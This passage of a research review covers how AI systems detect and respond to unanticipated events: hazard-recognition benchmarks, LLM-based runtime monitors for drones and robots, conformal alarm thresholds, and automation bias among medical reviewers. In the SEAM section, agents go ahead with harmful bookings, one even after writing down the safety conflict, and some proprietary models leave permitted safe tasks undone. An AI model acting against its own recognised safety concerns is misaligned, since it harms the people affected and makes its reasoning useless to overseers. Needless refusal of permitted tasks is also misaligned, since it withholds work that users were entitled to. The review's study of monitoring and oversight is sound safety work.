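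The study has one author, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. Shin has published the code and the judges' decisions, but not most of the images. Shin's audit found that two of the 12 source images were duplicates of others and two were not X-rays (one was a drawing and the other a photograph of equipment). Removing them did not change the direction of any result. The 64 texts also share much of their wording. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for Haiku's 53% runs from 33% to 73%, so the exact rates are uncertain but the fall from nearly 100% is clear.

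Newer models have replaced those in the study, and Opus 4.8 shows that the fault is not inevitable. Several other tests from 2025 and 2026 address a similar question in models that give advice or take actions, but none uses Shin's three instructions.

### Tests of models that advise and act

In these tests, models missed dangers even though nobody told them to ignore anything. *IS-Bench* (2025) gave household tasks to models controlling simulated robots. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% safely. The models could generally follow safety conditions when the instruction stated them, so their main weakness was recognising the risk. Similarly, *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) found that even leading models often overlooked hidden hazards in pictures when given ordinary requests, while the fairly small Gemma-3-12B failed in only 2.9% of cases after receiving a safety policy for the type of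 danger.

*PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train an assistant to respond to dangers it would otherwise leave out. The assistant sees a scene and can look up facts about the people in it. The emergencies in its training showed only people who had collapsed or were in distress, while the tests added other kinds, including electrical hazards and dangerous animals. After training, the assistant both dealt with the hazard and used the relevant personal fact in 28.6% of cases, up from 12.9%. Results also improved on the kinds of hazard it had not trained on, which is modest evidence that learning to respond to some dangers can help with others. The first stage of training also taught the assistant a stock response, which was to advise staying still. It gave this advice in 20.5% of the emergencies that did not call for it, compared with 1.8% before training.

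Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report the most informative newer test in *SEAM*. They gave 600 office tasks to agents, which are models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking. One page shows that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent can recognise the danger only by combining the two pages. Server logs recorded whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the main results do not depend on judgements by language models.

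Apart from two specialised agents and the proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger, they did so in 1.1% to 22%. Reasoning helped here, unlike in Shin's small test of GPT-5, but did not prevent all the harmful actions. When asked separately about the same pages, the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues examined recommended stopping in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases, yet they went ahead in 18% to 51% when performing the task. One version of DeepSeek wrote down the conflict in more than 80% of its harmful runs and confirmed the booking anyway. In those runs at least, the model had detected the danger, which Shin's experiment could not establish.

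The proprietary models caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they also left some safe tasks undone. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action and completed 78% of the matching safe tasks, while most of the other general models completed well over 90%. GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning effort came closest to combining low harm with high completion, with 3.6% harmful actions and 84% of the safe tasks completed. Such caution reduces harm, but a company would have to decide how many needless refusals it can accept.

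Zhou and colleagues also tried telling the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, much like Shin's open instruction. For a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on, this reduced harmful actions from 50% to 28%. When the user named the specific danger, the figure was about 2%, but users can do this only if somebody has already noticed the danger.

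## Broadly trained models as watchers over narrow ones

Engineers could use a broadly pretrained model as a runtime monitor to detect dangers while the narrow system continues its task unchanged. But large models are slow, and most unusual things are harmless. A monitor for a moving machine has to raise an alarm quickly, then determine whether the alarm matters while the machine still has safe options.

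### A fast check and a slow one

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide this work between two language models. The goal is to catch situations where every component works properly but the planned action is still wrong. For example, a delivery drone may locate its landing pad precisely but should not land if burning debris covers it.

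The fast check needs a record of normal operation. An object detector turns each stored camera image into a short description of the visible objects. A small language model then converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. During a flight, the system does the same for the current scene and compares its embedding *e* with every stored embedding eᵢ. In the simplest version, the strangeness score is

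s(e) = −max over i of (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists with the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A scene's score is the negative of its similarity to its closest match, so stranger scenes score higher. For example, a scene with a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.95, while one with a similarity of 0.60 scores −0.60. In most of the tests, the alarm threshold was the score that 95% of normal scenes stay below when compared with one another.

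An alarm starts the slow check. A larger language model receives the description, the drone's task and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field. It reasons in writing, then either lets the drone continue or picks a fallback.

The fast check took about 0.05 seconds on a small onboard computer. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene. The drone would fly about 47 metres in that time at 2.5 metres per second, its average speed in one simulation.

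The drone's planning software constantly calculates a normal route to the goal and an escape route to each of several landing zones. The escape routes all begin with the same stretch, which lasts as long as the slow model may need to answer. After an alarm, the drone flies this shared stretch, usually slowing down, so every landing zone is still within reach when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will then reach the chosen zone within a fixed time if the answer arrives on time and the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate.

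In 500 simulated flights, a hazard appeared at a random moment and the slow language model had 1.5 seconds to answer. The drone reached the zone the model chose every time. A planner that kept escape routes but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived reached it in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right zone.

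In flights with a real drone, the goal was to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the language model, GPT-3.5, diverted the flight to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it had the drone hover in a holding area. A keyboard on the floor also set off the fast check because it did not appear in the stored scenes, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. The model was allowed 4.3 seconds to answer, a limit it had exceeded in about one in 20 trial queries. No answer was late during the flights, but the proof would not cover a late one.

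### How reliable the two judgements are

In a test with written scenes for an imaginary air taxi, the fast check correctly classified 94% as normal or unusual, compared with 86% for GPT-4 when it reasoned about each object in turn. Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference to the stored record of what is normal for this particular aircraft, which was a better guide than general knowledge alone. The fast check did worse when the record covered fewer kinds of normal object.

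The slow check then had to separate dangerous oddities from harmless ones. GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. In a simpler warehouse test it made no mistakes. A hazard leads to a fallback only if both checks succeed. If the fast check flagged 95% of hazards and the slow check recognised 89% of those, the system would respond to about 85% of all hazards.

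False alarms do fairly little harm in this arrangement. A threshold at the 95% level flags about one normal scene in 20. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm ended the flight, but here each alarm only slows the flight for a short period.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the fast check on images from a driving simulator. The hazards included a stop sign printed on a billboard and a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. The best text-based version was 94% accurate when the researchers corrected the object detector's descriptions by hand, but 70% accurate with the uncorrected ones. The detector had learned from real photographs and made mistakes with the simulator's graphics. A newer language model would probably judge a scene better than GPT-4, but it could not judge an object missing from the description.

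Another version skipped the descriptions and compared images directly. It worked well on routes for which it had stored normal scenes. When the researchers removed those scenes, false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because the monitor flagged unfamiliar scenery.

### What an alarm threshold can guarantee

Counting off 95% of past scores does not by itself guarantee anything about future ones. Conformal prediction is a method that does, under certain conditions. An engineer records the scores of *n* normal runs that played no part in training and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

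k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose nine successful runs score 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1, and the engineer will accept false alarms in 20% of normal runs. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 2.4. If the next run is also normal, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It exceeds 2.4 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%. The calculation works whatever the scores measure, but a stricter limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

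The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. This is reasonable if all the runs took place under the same conditions. If the robot moves to another building where even successful runs typically score 2.5, more than half of them may set off the alarm, and the engineer could not tell from the calculation that the assumption had failed.

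Moreover, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A failed run with a score of 1.5 goes unnoticed, however carefully the engineer set the threshold. The engineer could calibrate a second threshold on recorded failures to limit the share that the monitor misses, but this would work only for failures of the same kinds. A new kind of event is not exchangeable with anything on record, so no threshold calculated from the record can limit the chance of missing it.

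### Four newer monitors

Some monitors use the internal features of the system they watch. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which are broadly pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot movements. In several simulations, the features of failing runs were similar even when the tasks differed. The monitor is a small neural network that learns to recognise such features from recorded successes and failures, and it adds less than a millisecond to each step.

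Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, need no examples of failure. They found that a simple linear formula can estimate from a robot model's features how much of a task remains. Their monitor compares this estimate with the usual pace:

V(t) = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / usual duration)

If a task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10. If the estimate is that 80% remains, then V = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if V exceeds its threshold. A stalled robot triggers the alarm whatever the cause.

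A third approach uses a world model, which predicts what a camera will show next, on the premise that its predictions are worse in unfamiliar situations. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre, and found that the model's uncertainty was higher for inputs associated with failures. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained two world models for a robot that reads industrial gauges, one on successful readings and one on known failures. A video that neither model predicts well counts as unfamiliar. Both models build on a video component pretrained by Nvidia, so each needed only 14 training videos.

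*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor meant to predict when an object detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a broadly pretrained image model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. It learned from photographs labelled by whether the detector had found everyone in them.

All four groups tested their monitors on something that was not in the tuning data. The measures differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

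| Monitor | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, real robot arm | AUROC 0.868 | AUROC 0.642 | Three of 13 tasks |
| Task progress, simulation | AUROC 0.910 | AUROC 0.851 | Three of six tasks |
| Task progress, simulation | Not applicable | AUROC 0.960 | Image noise, blur, colour shifts and blocked views |
| World models, gauge readings | 91% to 92% correct | 91% correct | Glare, shadow and blur |
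| Missed people, share found in accepted images | 84.5% (64.3% without the monitor) | 34.2% (29.1% without the monitor) | Drawings, paintings, tattoos, handmade figures and bad weather |

The monitor for missed people lost most of its benefit on unfamiliar styles of image. It reduced the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5% on familiar photographs, but only from 70.9% to 65.8% in the unfamiliar styles. Bad weather matters far more for driving than tattoos or sketches do, and in bad weather the share fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. A much simpler detector, which flags images unlike those in training, did nearly as well across the unfamiliar styles. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar styles, which its own results contradict.

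SAFE did much better in simulation than on the real arm. Across four simulated tests, its average AUROC was 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks, slightly below its result on familiar ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common, which would explain the gap. They also used conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds on familiar tasks, then applied those thresholds to unfamiliar ones. In three of five tests, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit, as expected when the runs are not exchangeable.

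In the same simulation, the progress monitor did better than SAFE on disturbances SAFE had not trained on (0.960 compared with 0.894), but worse on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues have not tried their monitor on a real robot, where SAFE's accuracy fell most. When they changed the fruit named in an instruction, the monitor's estimate of progress hardly changed, so it would raise no alarm if a robot steadily carried out the wrong task. A retrained version did react to the changed instruction, but its estimates of normal progress were much less accurate.

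The gauge results look excellent but depend heavily on the threshold. At the 90% level, the monitor recognised 91% of the unfamiliar videos. At 95% it recognised 77%, and at 100%, which allows no false alarms among the calibration videos, it recognised none. Ho and colleagues used these same tests to judge 90% the best setting, so a fresh trial might well give a lower figure. They also say the conformal guarantee cannot be assumed, because conditions on site change.

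Glare and blur are mild examples of the unexpected. Each group chose its own unfamiliar cases, which were either new tasks of a familiar kind or pictures that looked different. No group tested anything as strange as a person trapped under a vehicle.

### Choosing a response

The inspection robot moves on to the next gauge after a success, revisits the gauge later after a known failure, and zooms in and tries again if a distant view produces an unfamiliar, blurry image. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays. That is acceptable for a robot standing in front of a gauge but far too slow for a car.

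Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements for responding to events outside a system's design. The system should:

1. usually survive in places where one mistake can be catastrophic;
2. cope with actions that it cannot undo;
3. handle long tasks with several goals, some of which may conflict;
4. allow for sensors that show only part of the situation;
5. learn new strategies and change old ones as the world changes;
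6. respond as fast as the situation demands, and think for longer when there is time;
7. deal with an event the first time it occurs, and continue its mission if possible;
8. improve after only a few encounters with similar events.

They then assess the common ways of responding. The table gives the main weaknesses they identify.

| Response | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Preset fallback | Often abandons the task, does not improve, and is safe only if the designers' assumptions hold |
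| Lengthy deliberation | Too slow in an emergency, and may lack the knowledge needed to survive or continue |
| Return to a familiar state | May be impossible if earlier steps cannot be undone, may abandon the task, and does not improve |
| Response chosen by type of novelty | Ignores how urgent or threatening the event is |
| Deliberation up to a time limit, then a fallback | The limit may not suit the situation, and the system does not improve |

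Wray and colleagues conclude that no existing approach, including the combinations, meets all eight requirements. They consider deliberation with a fallback to be one of the approaches that come closest. Deliberation can find a way to continue the task, and if it runs out of time, the fallback may still prevent a disaster.

The drone design of Sinha and colleagues is a more careful combination of this kind. The drone changes its flight path to give the language model time to answer, rather than simply cutting it off at a deadline. It can also resume its mission after a harmless surprise. But it can only choose from landing zones that somebody has supplied, so it would have no good option if all of them were unsafe. It also doesn't learn from alarms, so it would slow down for the same keyboard on every flight. Sinha and colleagues suggest adding such learning, and say that whether the language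 model chooses correctly needs further study.

Not every system needs to meet all eight requirements. A system that reads medical images can leave an unclear case to a doctor, and its makers can improve it between versions, so it doesn't need to learn by itself. The requirements are more useful for a machine that must keep acting and whose preset response can cause harm, as Cruise's pull-over did.

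Wray and colleagues think people generally meet the requirements, and argue that their proposed layer, modelled on people's quick judgements, could too. The system would move quickly to safety when a threat was urgent, and could take time to investigate when a situation was new but harmless. They have not implemented the proposal, so the claim is a hypothesis. The system would also have to learn which judgements call for which response. A key test, in their view, is whether that knowledge carries over from one field to another.

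### Letting the broad model act

Engineers could instead replace the narrow system with a broadly pretrained model that acts directly. Its general knowledge could affect every movement, and no separate monitor would have to describe the scene quickly enough. Vision-language-action models are an attempt to do this for robots. Nvidia's Alpamayo models do something similar for driving. They use camera video to produce a planned path and a written explanation of it.

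Broad pretraining has not made robot models reliable at new tasks. According to Gu and colleagues, evaluations of recent models found success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks covered in training, but only 30% to 60% on others. The models are still much more flexible than a robot program that can do only one task, but their failures are a reason to monitor them, and Gu and colleagues built SAFE for that purpose.

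Further training for a particular job can remove some of a model's breadth. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a version of the broadly pretrained robot model π0.5 that had received extra training on a set of simulated tasks. One task was to put a named fruit on a plate. When they changed the name to another fruit in the scene, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten attempts. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of two objects, it grasped the right one in only three of 18 attempts, though failed grasps counted as errors, so it may have aimed correctly a little more often. It usually reached for the place where the fruit had been, as a narrow system that had memorised the layout would.

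A written explanation, such as the one Alpamayo produces, could give a monitor something useful to check before the car moves, but only if the explanation reflects what determines the car's path. The office agent that wrote down a safety conflict and then confirmed the spa booking shows that a model's action can fail to follow its reasoning. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside π0.5. They could read task progress from its features, but when they altered that signal, the robot's movements did not change to match. They tried only one way of altering it, so the result is tentative.

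A separate monitor can catch a mismatch between a model's words and its planned movement by comparing the planned path with the scene. It is less useful if it misses the same things as the model it monitors. If both are built from the same pretrained model, they are likely to share some errors, just as the learned weather models tended to fail on the same records.

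## Human reviewers: a sepsis alarm in the pandemic and experiments on trust in machines

A human reviewer has much more varied experience than a narrow system, and so might catch errors that a second model would share with the first. The evidence from hospitals is mixed. In 2020, nurses noticed that a widely used sepsis alarm was firing too often during the pandemic. In experiments, however, even very experienced doctors often accepted wrong outputs or missed what the software had left out.

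### A sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, calculates a risk score from a patient's medical record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused these alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

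Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alert counts matched what the nurses reported. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives average daily figures for the 24 hospitals combined.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
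|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. Two weeks after the first case, the number was only 6% above its pre-pandemic peak, but the share had already risen from its usual 9% or 10% to 15%.

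The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong. Wong and colleagues did not test their accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the cancellations cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the patients whose operations were cancelled would have had an alert, the remaining 6,634 patients would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model wrongly flagged as septic.

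*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the alerts as spurious but does not count how many were true or false. The two publications are not independent, since Karandeep Singh co-wrote both and heads Michigan's clinical intelligence committee, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Pausing the alerts was probably reasonable whether or not they were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong care for a COVID-19 patient. But the hospital also lost its alerts for patients who did have bacterial sepsis, and neither publication estimates the resulting harm.

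### Ordinary records with a new meaning

According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This changed p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, so it is not covariate shift.

Suppose that before the pandemic, 30 of every 100 patients with a certain combination of fever, pulse and breathing rate had bacterial sepsis. During the first wave, many patients with the same readings have COVID-19, and only 10 of every 100 have bacterial sepsis. A model trained on the earlier patients will still estimate the risk at 30%. Adding more records from before 2020 would only narrow the margin of error around that incorrect estimate.

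A detector that examines one record at a time could easily miss this change, because fevers and fast breathing are common in the training data. Unlike an airplane shown to a pet classifier, a single COVID-19 patient's record did not have to be unusual. The change was visible in the total number of alerts, which rose from about 40 a day to about 57 at an average hospital in the study. If alerts occurred independently, a daily count of 40 would typically vary by about 6 (the square root of 40), so a lasting rise to 57 would stand out within days.

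A count of alerts, like Vara's monitor for mammograms, is unlikely to reveal a single strange case. If a new disease replaced an old one and caused the same number of fevers, the total would stay the same even though the alerts had lost their meaning. Staff could discover this only by comparing alerts with later diagnoses. Gradual changes are also hard to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, it would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis than it would have in the original period, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. A decline spread over almost a decade is unlikely to prompt complaints in any particular month.

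Finlayson and colleagues recommend that doctors and nurses report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, while a committee monitors the model's performance and watches for changes in equipment, software and patients. Recognizing some of the changes they describe requires knowledge from outside the medical record. After a celebrity's diagnosis, for instance, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests. A person who follows the news can work out why the patients have changed, but a model that receives only test results and symptoms has no information about the cause.

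The Michigan nurses also had the advantage of experiencing the problem directly, because each unnecessary alert interrupted their work. If the pandemic had instead made the model issue too few alerts, they would have had no extra alerts to complain about.

### Accepting a wrong answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. These two errors need different remedies, because only incorrect advice gives the reviewer something to question.

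According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

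Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

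Doctors given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free AI advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial does not show how much worse the doctors given flawed advice did than they would have without AI.

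*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows why that matters. In its trial, pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI help.

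The AI therefore rarely misled the pathologists, but they were a weak safeguard against its errors. They gave the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases, largely because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. Reviewers who make the same mistakes as a machine cannot correct those mistakes, even if they do not trust it too much.

The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

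#### How the advice appears

The way advice is presented can affect how often people follow it when it is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some received no AI help, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw little more than the diagnosis gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong top answer in 63% to 80%.

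This is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on one answer too early. The comparison is not entirely fair because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been harder for people too. The step-by-step format also gave the best overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists without AI.

Warnings can help if they are strong or specific enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the drawbacks of a detection tool made no difference, while a stronger warning reduced their reliance on it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors, half of whom saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic-light rating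 for each recommendation. Those shown the figure and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, so a wrong recommendation could still be rated green if all three missed the error.

### Missing what the machine left out

An unanticipated event is more likely to cause a missing warning than a wrong one, because a system isn't built to flag something its makers never considered. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts cope with missing warnings. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas.

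The tool had missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of them (about ten) without the tool, but only 39% (between five and six) with it. This is a more direct test of harm than the trial in Pakistan, because the same people had read the same images without AI.

Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers partly to readers searching less. When reading these cancers, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% fall seems too small to explain losing almost half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, much as most of the radiologists who overlooked the pasted-in gorilla had looked straight at it.

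The readers sometimes overruled the tool. On 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. One possible reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers suggest that makers concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. Makers cannot do this just by adding marks, because readers took longer over images with more of them, spending 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none.

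The experiment was a small pilot. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than it would be in a clinic, and the reading with AI always followed the reading without it. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could be quite different in ordinary practice.

AI help can still improve results overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms more accurately with AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) describes how they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient unless the cancer is outside the marked areas, where they could overlook it. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that AI raised readers' AUROC from 0.689 to 0.900, although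 when the AI missed an abnormality, they accepted its mistake 70% of the time.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. If the same pattern applied to a machine's errors, reviewers would become less effective as the machine improved. A machine that erred in 10% of cases would leave 1.6% of cases wrong after review, and one that erred in 1% would leave 0.3%. The better machine would still be safer, but review would help less than its designers might assume.

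### Information the machine does not have

People are most useful when they know something relevant that the machine does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the AI's judgement and their own as independent evidence. If a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, treating their judgements as independent partly counts the same evidence twice. People can evidently trust a machine too little in general and still accept its mistakes.

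Reviewers do sometimes resist a wrong output. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI tool and seven radiologists on X-rays of children with a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances at least five of the seven disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. Most of these were fractures that the AI had missed. However, a majority of seven is much more reliable than the single reviewer most hospitals could afford, and the figure leaves out AI errors that most of the radiologists agreed with.

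Some doctors doubt that routine human review is worth keeping. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, as summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together. That is a serious argument against having a doctor reconsider every routine result, but a weaker one against all human oversight, because average performance on familiar cases is a poor guide to performance on a new disease.

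### Ways to organise the review

These findings make it possible to compare four ways of using reviewers.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading each case before seeing the output | Unusual single cases that a person recognises unaided | Cases that are hard for both person and machine |
| Auditing a random sample | Frequent errors, including missing warnings | Rare errors, and harm that occurs before the audit |
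| Watching totals | Changes that affect many cases at once | A single strange case, or a change that leaves the totals the same |
| Reviewing only when an alarm sounds | False alarms, and flagged cases that need judgement | Anything that does not set off the alarm |

#### Reading before seeing the output

Kunar trained students to look for cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. The students missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before the machine's marks appeared than when they saw both together, and they raised no more false alarms. When looking at the marks was optional, they did so in only 34% of trials. Radiologists might behave differently. Kunar also cites evidence that people search less of an image at first if they know the machine's marks will follow, because they expect the machine to catch what they miss.

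A trial with 70 American doctors gives less support for having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that doctors scored 82% if they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, 85% if they saw the AI's first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI was right most of the time, so the trial mainly tested how well doctors benefit from good advice, not how well they resist bad advice.

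Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers could depend on the doctor's. When the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the purpose is to get two independent opinions, the AI should not see the doctor's answer either.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends reading the scan before consulting the machine and writing down every disagreement with it. He explains that after a year this record shows where the tool fails in that department.

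Another option is to use the AI only after the doctor has finished the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and helped identify confirmed misses in 0.1% of them, or about 25. This preserves the breadth of the doctor's reading but saves no time. It also catches mainly what the doctor failed to see. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* acknowledges that the system would not flag a nodule that the doctor had reported but wrongly called harmless.

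#### Audits and totals

The radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate collection of images representative of its patients (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Such an audit should detect a faulty software update, but it would not detect a new disease, because a fixed collection contains only patients from before the disease appeared.

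A fresh sample would be better for that purpose. In the earlier example, where the share of true sepsis cases fell from 30% to 10%, an audit of 100 recent alerts would make the change obvious. Auditors also need to examine patients without alerts, preferably before seeing the model's score, because nobody has complained about those cases.

Watching totals takes much less work, since software can do the counting, but a person still has to decide what a change means. A hospital that automatically switched off its sepsis alarm after a 43% rise in alerts would also switch it off during a real outbreak of bacterial infections, when it needed the alarm most.

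#### Waiting for an alarm

Reviewing cases only when an alarm sounds saves the most work and does not require the constant attention that the safety driver in Tempe failed to maintain. But the reviewer depends on the machine to flag the difficult cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a sepsis model gave alerts for 62% of 1,049 hospital stays with sepsis. A doctor who relied on the alerts would have received none for the other 400 or so. About six of every seven alerts would have been false.

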